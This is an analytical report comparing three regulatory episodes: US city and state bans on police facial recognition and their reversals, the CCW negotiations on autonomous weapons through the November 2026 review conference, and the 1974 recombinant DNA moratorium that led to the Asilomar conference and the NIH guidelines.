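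The law also addressed the objection about accuracy by allowing only software that has scored at least 98% "true positives" in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. That figure measures how often the software finds the right person when that person is in the database. If police run 1,000 searches and the offender's photograph is on file in 600 of them, software that scores 98% finds about 588 offenders. The figure does not cover the other 400 searches. In those, the software may still offer the closest faces it has, which can lead to wrongful arrests.

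A ban that rests on error rates is vulnerable to this kind of replacement. In 2019 NIST found that many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. The best algorithms showed far smaller gaps, and vendors have improved since. A perfect algorithm would not satisfy people who object to the scanning itself, but much of the case made to American councils was about mistakes.

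New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, after its police admitted hiding their use of it from the council for years, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2022). Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) reports that homicides over two years were 67% higher than in the two years before, and that the police superintendent asked the council to repeal the ban, saying his officers needed every possible tool. Reuters also points to heavier lobbying by the software's developers.

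The New Orleans council voted 4–2 on 21 July 2022 to allow facial recognition again. Police need a judge's approval and may use it only for 39 listed violent crimes, according to Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022). The EU later set similar conditions for live scanning. The ACLU of Louisiana said that the police and the ordinance's sponsors had both admitted having no evidence that the technology would reduce violence. In 2023, Politico reviewed nearly a year of requests and found that most searches had failed to identify a suspect and that almost all of them were of Black people.

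### The companies and Congress

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies restricted their sales of facial recognition within a few days of each other. IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon paused police use of its Rekognition software for a year, and in 2021 extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a federal law regulated it.

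These promises lost the companies little business, since none of the three was a main supplier to the police. Clearview AI, NEC, Idemia and other specialists kept selling to them. Congress has never passed the law that Microsoft set as its condition, so the pause Microsoft announced has become an open-ended refusal.

The same month, Democrats in both chambers announced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. The announcement from Rep. Ayanna Pressley's office, *Reps. Pressley, Jayapal, Tlaib, Clarke & Sens. Markey, Merkley Announce Legislation* (2020), mentions the companies' pledges as background. Sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2021, 2023 and September 2026. Neither chamber has voted on it.

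IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026) sets out the current terms:

- Federal agencies could not use systems that identify people by face, voice or gait, and no federal money could pay for them.
- States and cities would have to adopt similar moratoriums to keep certain federal grants, including some for policing.
- Courts could not admit information that agencies had collected in breach of the law.
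- People could sue over the unlawful use of their data.

The bill proposes a ban, despite its title, because only another act of Congress could lift the prohibition. A bill that paused federal use for two years might have attracted some Republicans. At a House hearing in May 2019, Jim Jordan, one of the chamber's most conservative members, had said it was time for a "time out". But nearly all the sponsors have been Democrats, and they have increasingly targeted the agencies at the centre of Donald Trump's deportation policy. In February 2026 some of them introduced a narrower bill to ban use by the immigration agencies (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use*, 2026). Meanwhile the agencies have expanded their use of facial recognition, including through a mobile app that lets officers scan faces.

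### Police who broke the rules

Police have got round bans by asking other forces to run searches for them. In May 2024 The Washington Post reported from police documents that officers in Austin and San Francisco had repeatedly sent photographs of suspects to forces that still had the software. San Francisco's officers did so at least five times, without getting a match. The department later admitted to six cases, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*, and Secure Justice, a non-profit group, sued the city. The 30-day clause from 2019 makes such suits harder, because nobody can sue over a violation that the city corrects within 30 days.

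Conditional permission has not worked better than a ban. In New Orleans, Project NOLA, a non-profit run by a former police officer, operated more than 200 facial recognition cameras and sent officers live alerts when someone on a list walked past. EPIC's *Project Dystopia* points out that the city's 2022 ordinance allowed searches only in specific cases of violent crime and did not allow live scanning. Six forbidden searches in five years is few compared with a city-wide network of live alerts. Bans are also easier to check, because any search that police requested is evidence of a breach. To identify a breach of the New Orleans rules, an outsider has to know the crime, the judge's decision and the kind of camera.

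Wrongful arrests are the best-documented harm. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family for a theft he had not committed, after software matched his old driving-licence photograph to a shop's security video. His story became public on the day Boston's council voted, too late to have decided the vote. Opponents of Virginia's reversal raised his case with legislators, as a letter from the ACLU of Virginia (2022) shows, but lost. Detroit's council renewed the city's contract for the software a few months after the story broke. By 2026 more than a dozen such arrests were public, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*.

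The arrests changed the law, but mostly by producing a narrower rule that police may not arrest anyone on a match alone. Alabama adopted this rule in 2022, according to the Security Industry Association's *U.S. States and Cities Rethinking Bans, Setting Rules for Law Enforcement Use* (2022). In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky held that the Constitution already requires it. Alain Vizcay Osorio had gone to jail over a forged cheque after a detective in Florence allegedly relied solely on a match, although department policy treated matches only as leads. The judge let his suit proceed and refused the detective immunity at this stage, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

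Supporters of bans think this rule is too weak, and the Williams case supports their view. Besides the match, Detroit police had a security contractor who picked Williams's photograph out of a line-up, but she had only watched the video and had never seen the thief in person. Software that searches millions of faces for a lookalike will tend to find someone who also looks right to a witness. Detroit accepted this point when it settled with Williams in 2024, and agreed not to base a line-up on a match without independent evidence.

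### Which bans lasted

| Place | What it banned | Had local police been using it? | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2019 | Use by city departments | No; testing stopped in 2017 | In force |
| Boston, 2020 | Use by city departments | No | In force |
| Portland, 2020 | Use by city departments and by businesses open to the public | No | In force |
| Minneapolis, 2021 | Use by city departments | Yes, to some extent | In force |
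| New Orleans, 2020 | Police use | Yes, in secret | Replaced by conditions in 2022 |
| Virginia, 2021 | Use by local and campus police | Yes, in some areas | Replaced by conditions in 2022 |
| California, 2020 | Use with cameras that officers wear or carry | A little; San Diego officers scanned faces with phones and tablets | Lapsed in 2023 |

Concern about crime was the stated reason in New Orleans and part of the background in Virginia, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Portland kept its ban despite a record number of homicides in 2021. Prior police use of the technology fits the pattern better. A force that has lost a working tool can name cases in which it would have helped, and officers who know the software will ask for it back. San Francisco's police had no system in use to restore. When New Orleans lifted its ban, the mayor welcomed the technology's "return" in the City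 of New Orleans' *Mayor Cantrell Praises Passage of Facial Recognition Technology Ordinance* (2022).

Minneapolis is an exception because its ban has held even though its officers had run searches before it. Few California officers had ever used the tool in the way the state's ban prohibited, but the ban failed because a sunset clause required its supporters to win twice. Politics may also explain part of the pattern, since the cities whose police did without the technology were among the most liberal in the country. Seven cases are too few to separate these causes.

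San Francisco's ordinance offers a better comparison because it contained both a ban and a licensing system, which faced the same voters and the same police. The licensing system has since been weakened. In March 2024 voters passed Proposition E, which lets the police use a new surveillance tool for a year before they submit a policy for it, and then keep using it unless the board votes against it. *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* (Bultman, 2026) describes a further proposal to reduce oversight, which was before the board in July 2026. Proposition E left the facial recognition ban alone. Police wanted drones and cameras, which they had or could soon get, but they had done without facial recognition since 2017.

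The newer fights are about shops and arenas, where the technology is already in daily use. Erie County, in western New York, banned private collection of biometric data after the supermarket chain Wegmans used facial recognition, according to Next City's *Retailers are collecting your biometrics. Some local governments are fighting back* (2026). In New York City, a bill to stop businesses from scanning their customers had the support of the mayor's administration and a majority of the council by August 2026, according to Lane's *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (2026). If the bans in Virginia and New Orleans were undone because police already used the technology, it should be just as hard to stop retailers that have paid for these systems. But retailers have fewer allies on city councils than the police do, and they can't argue that they need the technology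 to reduce murders.

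## Autonomous weapons at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The facial recognition bans that lasted in American cities mostly covered a tool the local police did not use. The best-known success of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), its 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people, has a similar explanation, since armies had not yet widely used such lasers. The CCW is a 1980 treaty to which its members, now 128 states, add protocols on particular weapons. Since 2014 the members have been discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. On 21 November 2026, after an all-night session, they gave a group of experts two more years to write a document but did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

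### Why the laser ban passed

The laser protocol forbids its members to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, and it defines the degree of blindness by an eye-chart score. The ban covers only that purpose, so lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or disable an enemy's sensors remain lawful, even if they blind someone by accident.

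Blinding laser weapons already existed when they were banned. A Chinese firm was advertising one in 1995, and the US Army had programmes for lasers that could blind. The United States resisted a ban for years but renounced weapons designed to blind permanently in September 1995, a month before a conference in Vienna adopted the protocol. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had campaigned for a ban by describing a harm anyone could picture, a young soldier blinded for life. The protocol now has 111 parties, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). They include all five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

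### Landmines and cluster munitions

Members did less well with weapons that armies already owned in large numbers. In 1996 they tightened the convention's rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate one separately, under rules that allowed votes. The United States asked for an exception for its mines in Korea and declined to sign when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty banning landmines.

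Norway repeated the method with cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, after the CCW's members failed in 2006 to agree to negotiate a ban. Governments adopted the resulting treaty in Dublin in 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have joined neither ban.

The CCW's members kept discussing cluster munitions until 2011, when about 50 states rejected a US-backed draft that would have let armies keep newer models. Many of those states had already accepted the full ban and did not want a weaker rule beside it. This time, the consensus rule protected the stricter treaty by letting these states block the draft.

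### Ten years of mandates

Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Stop Killer Robots campaign in April 2013. That November the CCW's members told their chair to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records three such meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 the members set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts and scheduled ten days of meetings for 2017 (decision reproduced by Stop Killer Robots, 2017).

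In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles. The first confirms that international humanitarian law, the body of law on conduct in war, "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems". Another is that accountability cannot pass to a machine. None created a new duty, so both sides could accept them. Supporters of a treaty saw them as a starting point. The US government's *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) explains that the United States wanted the group to work out what existing law already requires of armies.

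Members usually adopt new protocols at review conferences, which take place every five years. At the December 2021 conference, most members wanted to start negotiations. Russia, India and the United States were among those that objected, and the Americans proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead. Members agreed to hold ten more days of talks about "possible measures".

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC then called for a treaty by 2026. The members made their next real decision in November 2023, at a meeting that lost more than a day because Russia blocked the rules of procedure, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*. They told the experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). An "instrument" can be a treaty or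 non-binding guidance, and "without prejudging its nature" kept both possible.

Governments that wanted more could outvote the others only at the UN General Assembly in New York, whose resolutions do not bind states. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, with American support. In 2025 its disarmament committee approved another with 156 votes in favour. That resolution asked the CCW's members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). In October 2026 the committee called on them to start negotiating, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and now the United States voted against, and China abstained.

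### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A drafter can define a blinding laser by what it is designed to do, but autonomy is harder to define because software can add it to a drone, a missile, a tank or a ship's gun. For decades, navies have had guns that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles, since a human would react too slowly, and hardly anyone wants to ban them.

The experts worked from a draft by their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes an autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons integrated with other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator intervening. It opens with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". The final version, from September 2026, excludes systems where the person planning or carrying out the attack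 chooses the specific target and the time of attack.

Three cases show what the definition covers. It excludes a drone whose operator picks out a tank on a screen, even if software steers the drone through the last kilometre after jamming cuts the radio link. It includes a drone that an officer sends to destroy any tank it finds in a valley over the next hour. It excludes a program that proposes targets for an officer to approve, even if the officer approves a hundred an hour and rejects none.

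States also argued for a decade over the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists China, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Russia, Ukraine and the United States among those that insisted on it. Others objected that the laws of war have no separate category of lethal weapons, and that a machine that wounds people or destroys a water plant raises the same problems. The word stayed in. France wanted a wide definition, and it and several other states pointed out that the definition would not itself ban the systems it covered. A wide definition is easier to accept if the bans come in a later clause.

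### Two tiers, and the words for human control

That later clause is the core of the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict all others. The ICRC's version would prohibit weapons whose behaviour their users cannot adequately predict, and weapons that target people. The restricted tier would include, for example, a system that attacks only military vehicles, within a limited area and time, while someone can still switch it off.

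Nearly all the argument is about what goes in the first tier, the prohibitions. In September 2026 France told a preparatory meeting that the experts' report confirmed the division into prohibitions and regulations, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report does contain both, but its prohibitions repeat the existing law of war. For example, a weapon that by its nature cannot tell soldiers from civilians was already unlawful. The ICRC complained in a working paper that the experts had agreed on no specific ban and had merely restated general principles. It noted that even a ban on unpredictable systems, which had broad support, did not reach the final text.

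The wording on human control went through a similar change.

| Wording | Where it comes from | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" | Campaigners since 2013, later the ICRC | A person must be able to understand, direct and stop the use of force; without that the weapon is unlawful |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | A US Defense Department directive of 2012 | Judgment, which may come when officers approve or launch the system, with no separate demand for control |
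| "Context-appropriate human judgment and control" | The chair's drafts of 2025 | Both, in a degree that varies with the situation |
| "Control and human judgment" | The September 2026 report | Both, as means of complying with the law of war |

Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes delegates arguing over the third version throughout the September 2025 session. At a January 2026 meeting, one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that did not allow such control, which would have made control a condition of legality, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. In the final wording, control is a means of complying with the law of war, so a government that thinks its weapon complies can say it has met the requirement. The word "human" also now describes only the judgment. In another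 United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the phrase set no new legal standard. Russia accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to decide its form.

### The September 2026 report

The experts adopted a report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, partly by deleting text they disagreed about. Few people had expected them to agree on anything. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, thought they might well fail because they were still divided over the definition of these weapons and over human control.

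The final text dropped references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch, which lists the deletions, says Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text. Earlier drafts covered all international law, but the final text covers only the law of war, so it leaves out the human rights law that governs police and border guards' use of force outside a war. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

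The surviving provisions still call for states to limit the kinds of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and to be able to stop or disable a system where feasible. States should also guard against biased data and "automation bias", people's habit of trusting a machine's answer. The chair called the result monumental. The United States was also pleased, above all with the definition, which it said had long eluded the group. Supporters of a treaty were less happy with the content but had gained an agreed basis for negotiations.

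In September 2025, 42 states had called for negotiations. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted over 40 such states at the start of the March 2026 session and over 70 by its end, after a group of African states joined. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, a majority. Larger figures in the press use a looser criterion. The campaign's count of 130 countries, which Edwards (2026) cites in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, includes any state that favours a binding instrument.

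### The conference of 16–21 November 2026

The review conference in Geneva had to decide what the experts on autonomous weapons would do next. Peru's ambassador, who had promised to be impartial, chaired the committee responsible for the subject. Julien Thöni, a Swiss diplomat, presided over the whole conference.

Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing argument for any new restriction and wanted the expert group to remain a place for discussion. The United States submitted a paper on 4 November proposing a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031. China had asked in September for a mandate acceptable to everyone and said it supported developing rules within the convention, without saying whether they should be binding.

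European states were split. On 22 October, France, Germany and Italy joined an Irish-led call by 50 states for a strict negotiating mandate. Britain did not join, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian. In September the British delegation had emphasised preserving consensus. France preferred negotiations but had already said it would work towards any mandate that everyone could accept. Austria, Belgium and Ireland went further, submitting a paper with Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama that asked for a draft protocol within a year. The ICRC wanted negotiations to start at once.

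| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| The seven states | A protocol | Draft to the members' meeting in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Another proposal in the conference papers | A protocol | Draft to the members' meeting in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument "without prejudging its nature" | Report to the members' meeting in 2028 | 10 a year |

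The conference's members never agreed on an agenda or rules of procedure, and they could not hold the formal review of existing protocols for which review conferences are named. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday.

Thöni told reporters that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" in the decision and settled on "elaborate" instead, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The experts must elaborate an instrument by consensus, setting out how the law of war applies to these weapons and how states should implement it. They must also consider whether the law needs to be codified or developed further. Their 2028 report is to recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether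 members should adopt it as a binding protocol.

In a statement carried by *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), the Swiss foreign ministry called this a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, and the ICRC (2026) regretted that members had failed to agree on clear and immediate negotiations. The mandate is a modest gain because the experts, who previously had only to list elements, now have to write the document and take a view on its legal force, a question governments had put off since 2013. But they can recommend a binding protocol only by consensus, so any state that refused to negotiate one in November can block that recommendation in 2028.

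### Who stopped it

Accounts differ on which states blocked agreement that night. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports that the Guardian attributed the collapse to Russian objections that the all-night session could not overcome. The legal news site Jurist blames both the United States and Russia, and says Russia raised procedural objections. A Swiss report quoted by Ziegler names only the United States among the opponents. The conference's final document records that members could not agree but does not name the states that objected.

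These accounts are compatible. The United States had put its opposition to a binding text in writing two weeks earlier, and Russia had stated its own in September. Under consensus, the last state to object gets the press attention, and others that share its view need not speak. If Russia had given way at four in the morning, the United States would have had to either accept a mandate it had argued against or block it alone. Russia did not, so neither the United States nor India, which had asked in September for more time to deliberate, had to choose.

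Both opponents made small concessions. Russia had wanted only discussion, but the experts will now draft a text. The United States had wanted five years and an advance decision that the document would not be binding. It accepted two years, with no decision yet on whether the document will be binding.

### The case for waiting

The United States argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Armies must distinguish fighters from civilians, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, and must take precautions in attack. The US government (2019) called these rules "a comprehensive framework" for autonomy in weapons. They bind the people who fight, whatever weapons they use. On this view, a commander who launches a machine that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer already breaks the law, and a new treaty would only add delay while governments ratify it.

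The second part of the argument is that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, as Russia argued in September and the United States in its November paper. An operator with a failing radio link may have to strike early or lose the weapon, whereas onboard software could wait for a clear shot or abort when a bus drives into view. A badly drafted ban could forbid the safer weapon and leave the cruder one lawful. Breaking Defense (2023) described a related American worry that a treaty would hinder life-saving uses in the countries that obey it.

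India added that states face different threats and that governments should avoid stigmatising a technology that is still developing. Japan and South Korea want rules that the main military powers will accept. The United States also argued that governments could apply a non-binding text immediately and revise it as technology changed.

Much of this is reasonable, including the point about speed, since the landmine treaty took over a year to enter into force after states signed it. But existing law governs decisions made by people. An officer who sends out a system that will choose its own target an hour later, in a place the officer cannot see, has to judge the harm to civilians before knowing what the target will be. Even if the existing rules apply, that does not settle how much the officer must know.

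The claim about precision concerns how well a weapon works, so it depends on testing. The deletion of "predictability" and "reliability" from the September report is therefore awkward for the states that rely on this claim, although the chair pointed out that the report still requires users to be able to understand a system's likely effects. Precision is no argument against the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, because a weapon whose behaviour nobody can foresee is not precise. It is a stronger argument against the other proposed ban, on weapons that target people, because software might in some circumstances identify an armed soldier more accurately than a frightened conscript would.

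Delay also means that each year a ban would require more armies to give up equipment they already have. In 2013 most armies would have had to give up only plans. Human Rights Watch refers to a growing number of reports that armies are already using autonomous weapons in battle.

### Whether lasers were the wrong model

The ICRC (2026) still cites the laser protocol as an example for autonomous weapons, arguing that early action works. But Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer (2021) argued in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* that the campaign's strategy was unlikely to succeed because campaigners had copied it from the fights over lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. Those campaigns targeted specific objects, whereas autonomy is a function. They advised campaigners to ask for a duty of human control instead of focusing on a category of weapon. They also thought it risky to rely on the argument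 that machines cannot obey the laws of war, because better software might remove that objection, and preferred the ethical argument against letting machines decide to kill.

| Weapon | What marks it out | What armies stood to lose | Where governments agreed the ban | United States, Russia, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Designed to blind permanently | A few programmes | The CCW, by consensus | All joined |
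| Landmines | A person's presence sets it off | Large stocks, long use | A separate conference | None joined |
| Cluster munitions | A container that releases bomblets | Large stocks, long use | A separate conference | None joined |
| Autonomous weapons | A function that software can add to most weapons | Little in 2013, much more in 2026 | No ban yet | All take part in the talks |

Events have confirmed two of the article's points. States did not agree on a definition until September 2026, and opponents of a treaty answered the legal argument by promising more careful machines. But the campaign followed much of the article's advice, some of it before the article appeared. Since 2019 it has asked for a general duty of human control alongside specific bans. Support grew a great deal in the following years, but the 2026 conference still ended much like the one in 2021.

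Landmines and cluster munitions, like blinding lasers, were easy to define, and their victims were easy to show, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both bans. The lasers seem to have been different because the main military powers had little use for them. Rosert and Sauer were therefore right that the laser ban was a poor model for autonomous weapons, but a better message would probably not have persuaded Russia and the United States, since Russia rejected any additional restrictions. Three bans cannot prove this, and campaigners may fairly reply that public pressure helped to change American policy on lasers in 1995, though the Pentagon could do without that weapon.

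A narrower ban would be closer to the laser protocol. The obvious candidate is the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, under which a competent army would lose little. The proposal did not survive September, which is the strongest evidence that some governments object to any binding limit, however small.

### Leaving the forum

Supporters of a treaty have two ways round the deadlock, one of which stays within the convention. Under Article 8, any member may propose a protocol, and if a majority of members agree, the UN must convene a conference on it. Panama raised this option in September, pointing to a paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore. By Human Rights Watch's count, 70 members favour negotiating, which is already a majority. But the conference would have to adopt a protocol the same way states adopted the convention, by consensus, so opponents could probably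 block the protocol.

The other way is to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. The General Assembly resolution that won 163 votes called for negotiations inside the CCW, so the vote doesn't show that a treaty by majority vote is within reach. South Africa, which wants a binding treaty, warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere. South Korea, India and Russia also opposed a parallel process. Apart from occasional US–China talks on AI, the convention is where the main military powers discuss autonomous weapons with one another.

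Bans negotiated outside the Convention have a mixed record. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, yet it hardly used such mines after 1991, which supporters credit partly to the stigma the treaty created. But in 2024 it supplied some to Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined.

A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia or China would, from the first day, bind neighbours that joined to limits those two countries had not accepted. 日本時事新聞 makes this argument for Japan, which would be bound while China, Russia and North Korea were not. Campaigners are less concerned because a treaty could set a standard that arms makers, exporters and allied armies follow even where governments do not sign. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on how useful the weapons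 turn out to be. The experts begin drafting on 1 March 2027.

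## The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 and the guidelines that replaced it

In July 1974 eleven American biologists published a letter that got their field to stop two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment. The pause lasted seven months, until safety rules tied to research grants began to replace it. A city council and several members of Congress then tried to impose stricter rules.

### What the biologists feared

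Researchers make recombinant DNA with enzymes that cut the DNA of different organisms at specific points and leave "sticky" ends, which attach to any other DNA cut the same way. They can splice a toad gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the gene each time it divides. The usual bacterium was *E. coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Biologists therefore worried that a gene for a toxin or for antibiotic resistance, or DNA from a tumour virus, might escape from a laboratory and spread among people.

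*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the alarm to an experiment that Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was planning in 1971. Berg meant to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, telephoned to object that the hybrid could end up in a bacterium that grows in the human gut, and Berg shelved that part of the work. By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. Scientists who heard Boyer describe this at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger, and the academy asked Berg for help.

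### Two kinds of experiment

Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- making plasmids that could give bacteria a toxin or a resistance to antibiotics that they did not already have, or a combination of resistances unknown in nature;
- linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA that copies itself.

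Experiments with other animal DNA could go ahead, although the letter urged researchers to weigh them carefully. The deferral would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Boyer and Cohen, whose own work the deferral would delay, both signed.

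According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, although many protested. The letter calling for the moratorium provided for no inspections, so this claim can only mean that nobody reported a breach. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped work he had already begun and sent colleagues 16 pages arguing that some of the limits should be tighter. Ephraim Anderson, who studied plasmids in London, was displeased because the version printed in *Nature* had dropped a word, which made the letter appear to cover research he had done for years.

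### Asilomar

About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the guests. The 16 journalists who attended could not publish their stories until the meeting ended. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the moratorium lifted without the detailed restrictions that one working group had drafted. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, promoted "biological containment", which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to live outside a laboratory.

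On the third evening a panel of lawyers described how an injured laboratory worker might sue, and one suggested that the secretary of labor could end up with the final say over the rules. Fredrickson thinks this strengthened the scientists' resolve to settle the matter themselves. The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and the participants approved it at noon the next day, with four or five voting against, including Watson and Cohen.

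*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) adopted the principle that containment should match the estimated risk and set out four levels of containment.

| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth; access for laboratory staff only; safety cabinets for work that makes a mist |
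| Moderate | Gloves; air pressure kept below that outside; bacteria and carriers that grow poorly elsewhere |
| High | Airlocks; showers on leaving; treated air and waste; bacteria and carriers tested to confirm that they cannot spread |

A scientist copying random pieces of frog DNA, for example, needed low-level containment and the safest bacteria available. Monkey DNA required the moderate level because it was more likely to contain viruses that could infect people. Most of the tumour-virus work that the 1974 letter had stopped could also resume at the moderate level. The conference still deferred experiments with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes, and cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

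The pause ended because the scientists had a plan for containment, though they could not yet show that it worked. Nobody had measured the hazards, and the weakened bacteria were still in development.

### Rules enforced through grants

The day after the conference, the new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976 and described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations (NIH, 1976). *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains that each permitted experiment received a grade for physical containment, from P1 (standard good practice) to P4 (an isolated, maximum-security laboratory). Experiments with the standard *E. coli* strain, K-12, also received a grade for biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. For EK2, a researcher had to show by laboratory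 tests that the bacteria and plasmids would rarely survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required tests in animals.

The guidelines prohibited six classes of experiment. They kept the Asilomar list and added the release of engineered organisms into the environment, work likely to worsen plant diseases, and the transfer of drug resistance where it could make a useful medicine less effective. The NIH set containment levels high at first and would lower them only on substantial evidence, which put the burden of proof on researchers who wanted looser rules.

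The guidelines bound the NIH's own laboratories and its roughly 25,000 grantees and contractors, who could lose their funding for violations. Other federal agencies soon imposed the same conditions on the researchers they paid. Because the guidelines were not law, companies using their own money were free to ignore them, though Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reports that most complied.

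Enforcement relied heavily on researchers to report their own violations. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the insulin gene with a plasmid that the NIH had not certified, then destroyed the clones and started again. The NIH learned of it from a journalist.

### A ban in Cambridge

On the day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for this research. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted a ban. On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, which covered only experiments at levels P3 and P4, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Harvard and MIT agreed to it, and the council later extended it to seven months in all.

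Meanwhile a board of local residents studied the question. None had done biological research, and the members included a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would, according to Cambridge Day. They unanimously recommended letting the work continue under the NIH rules with some additions.

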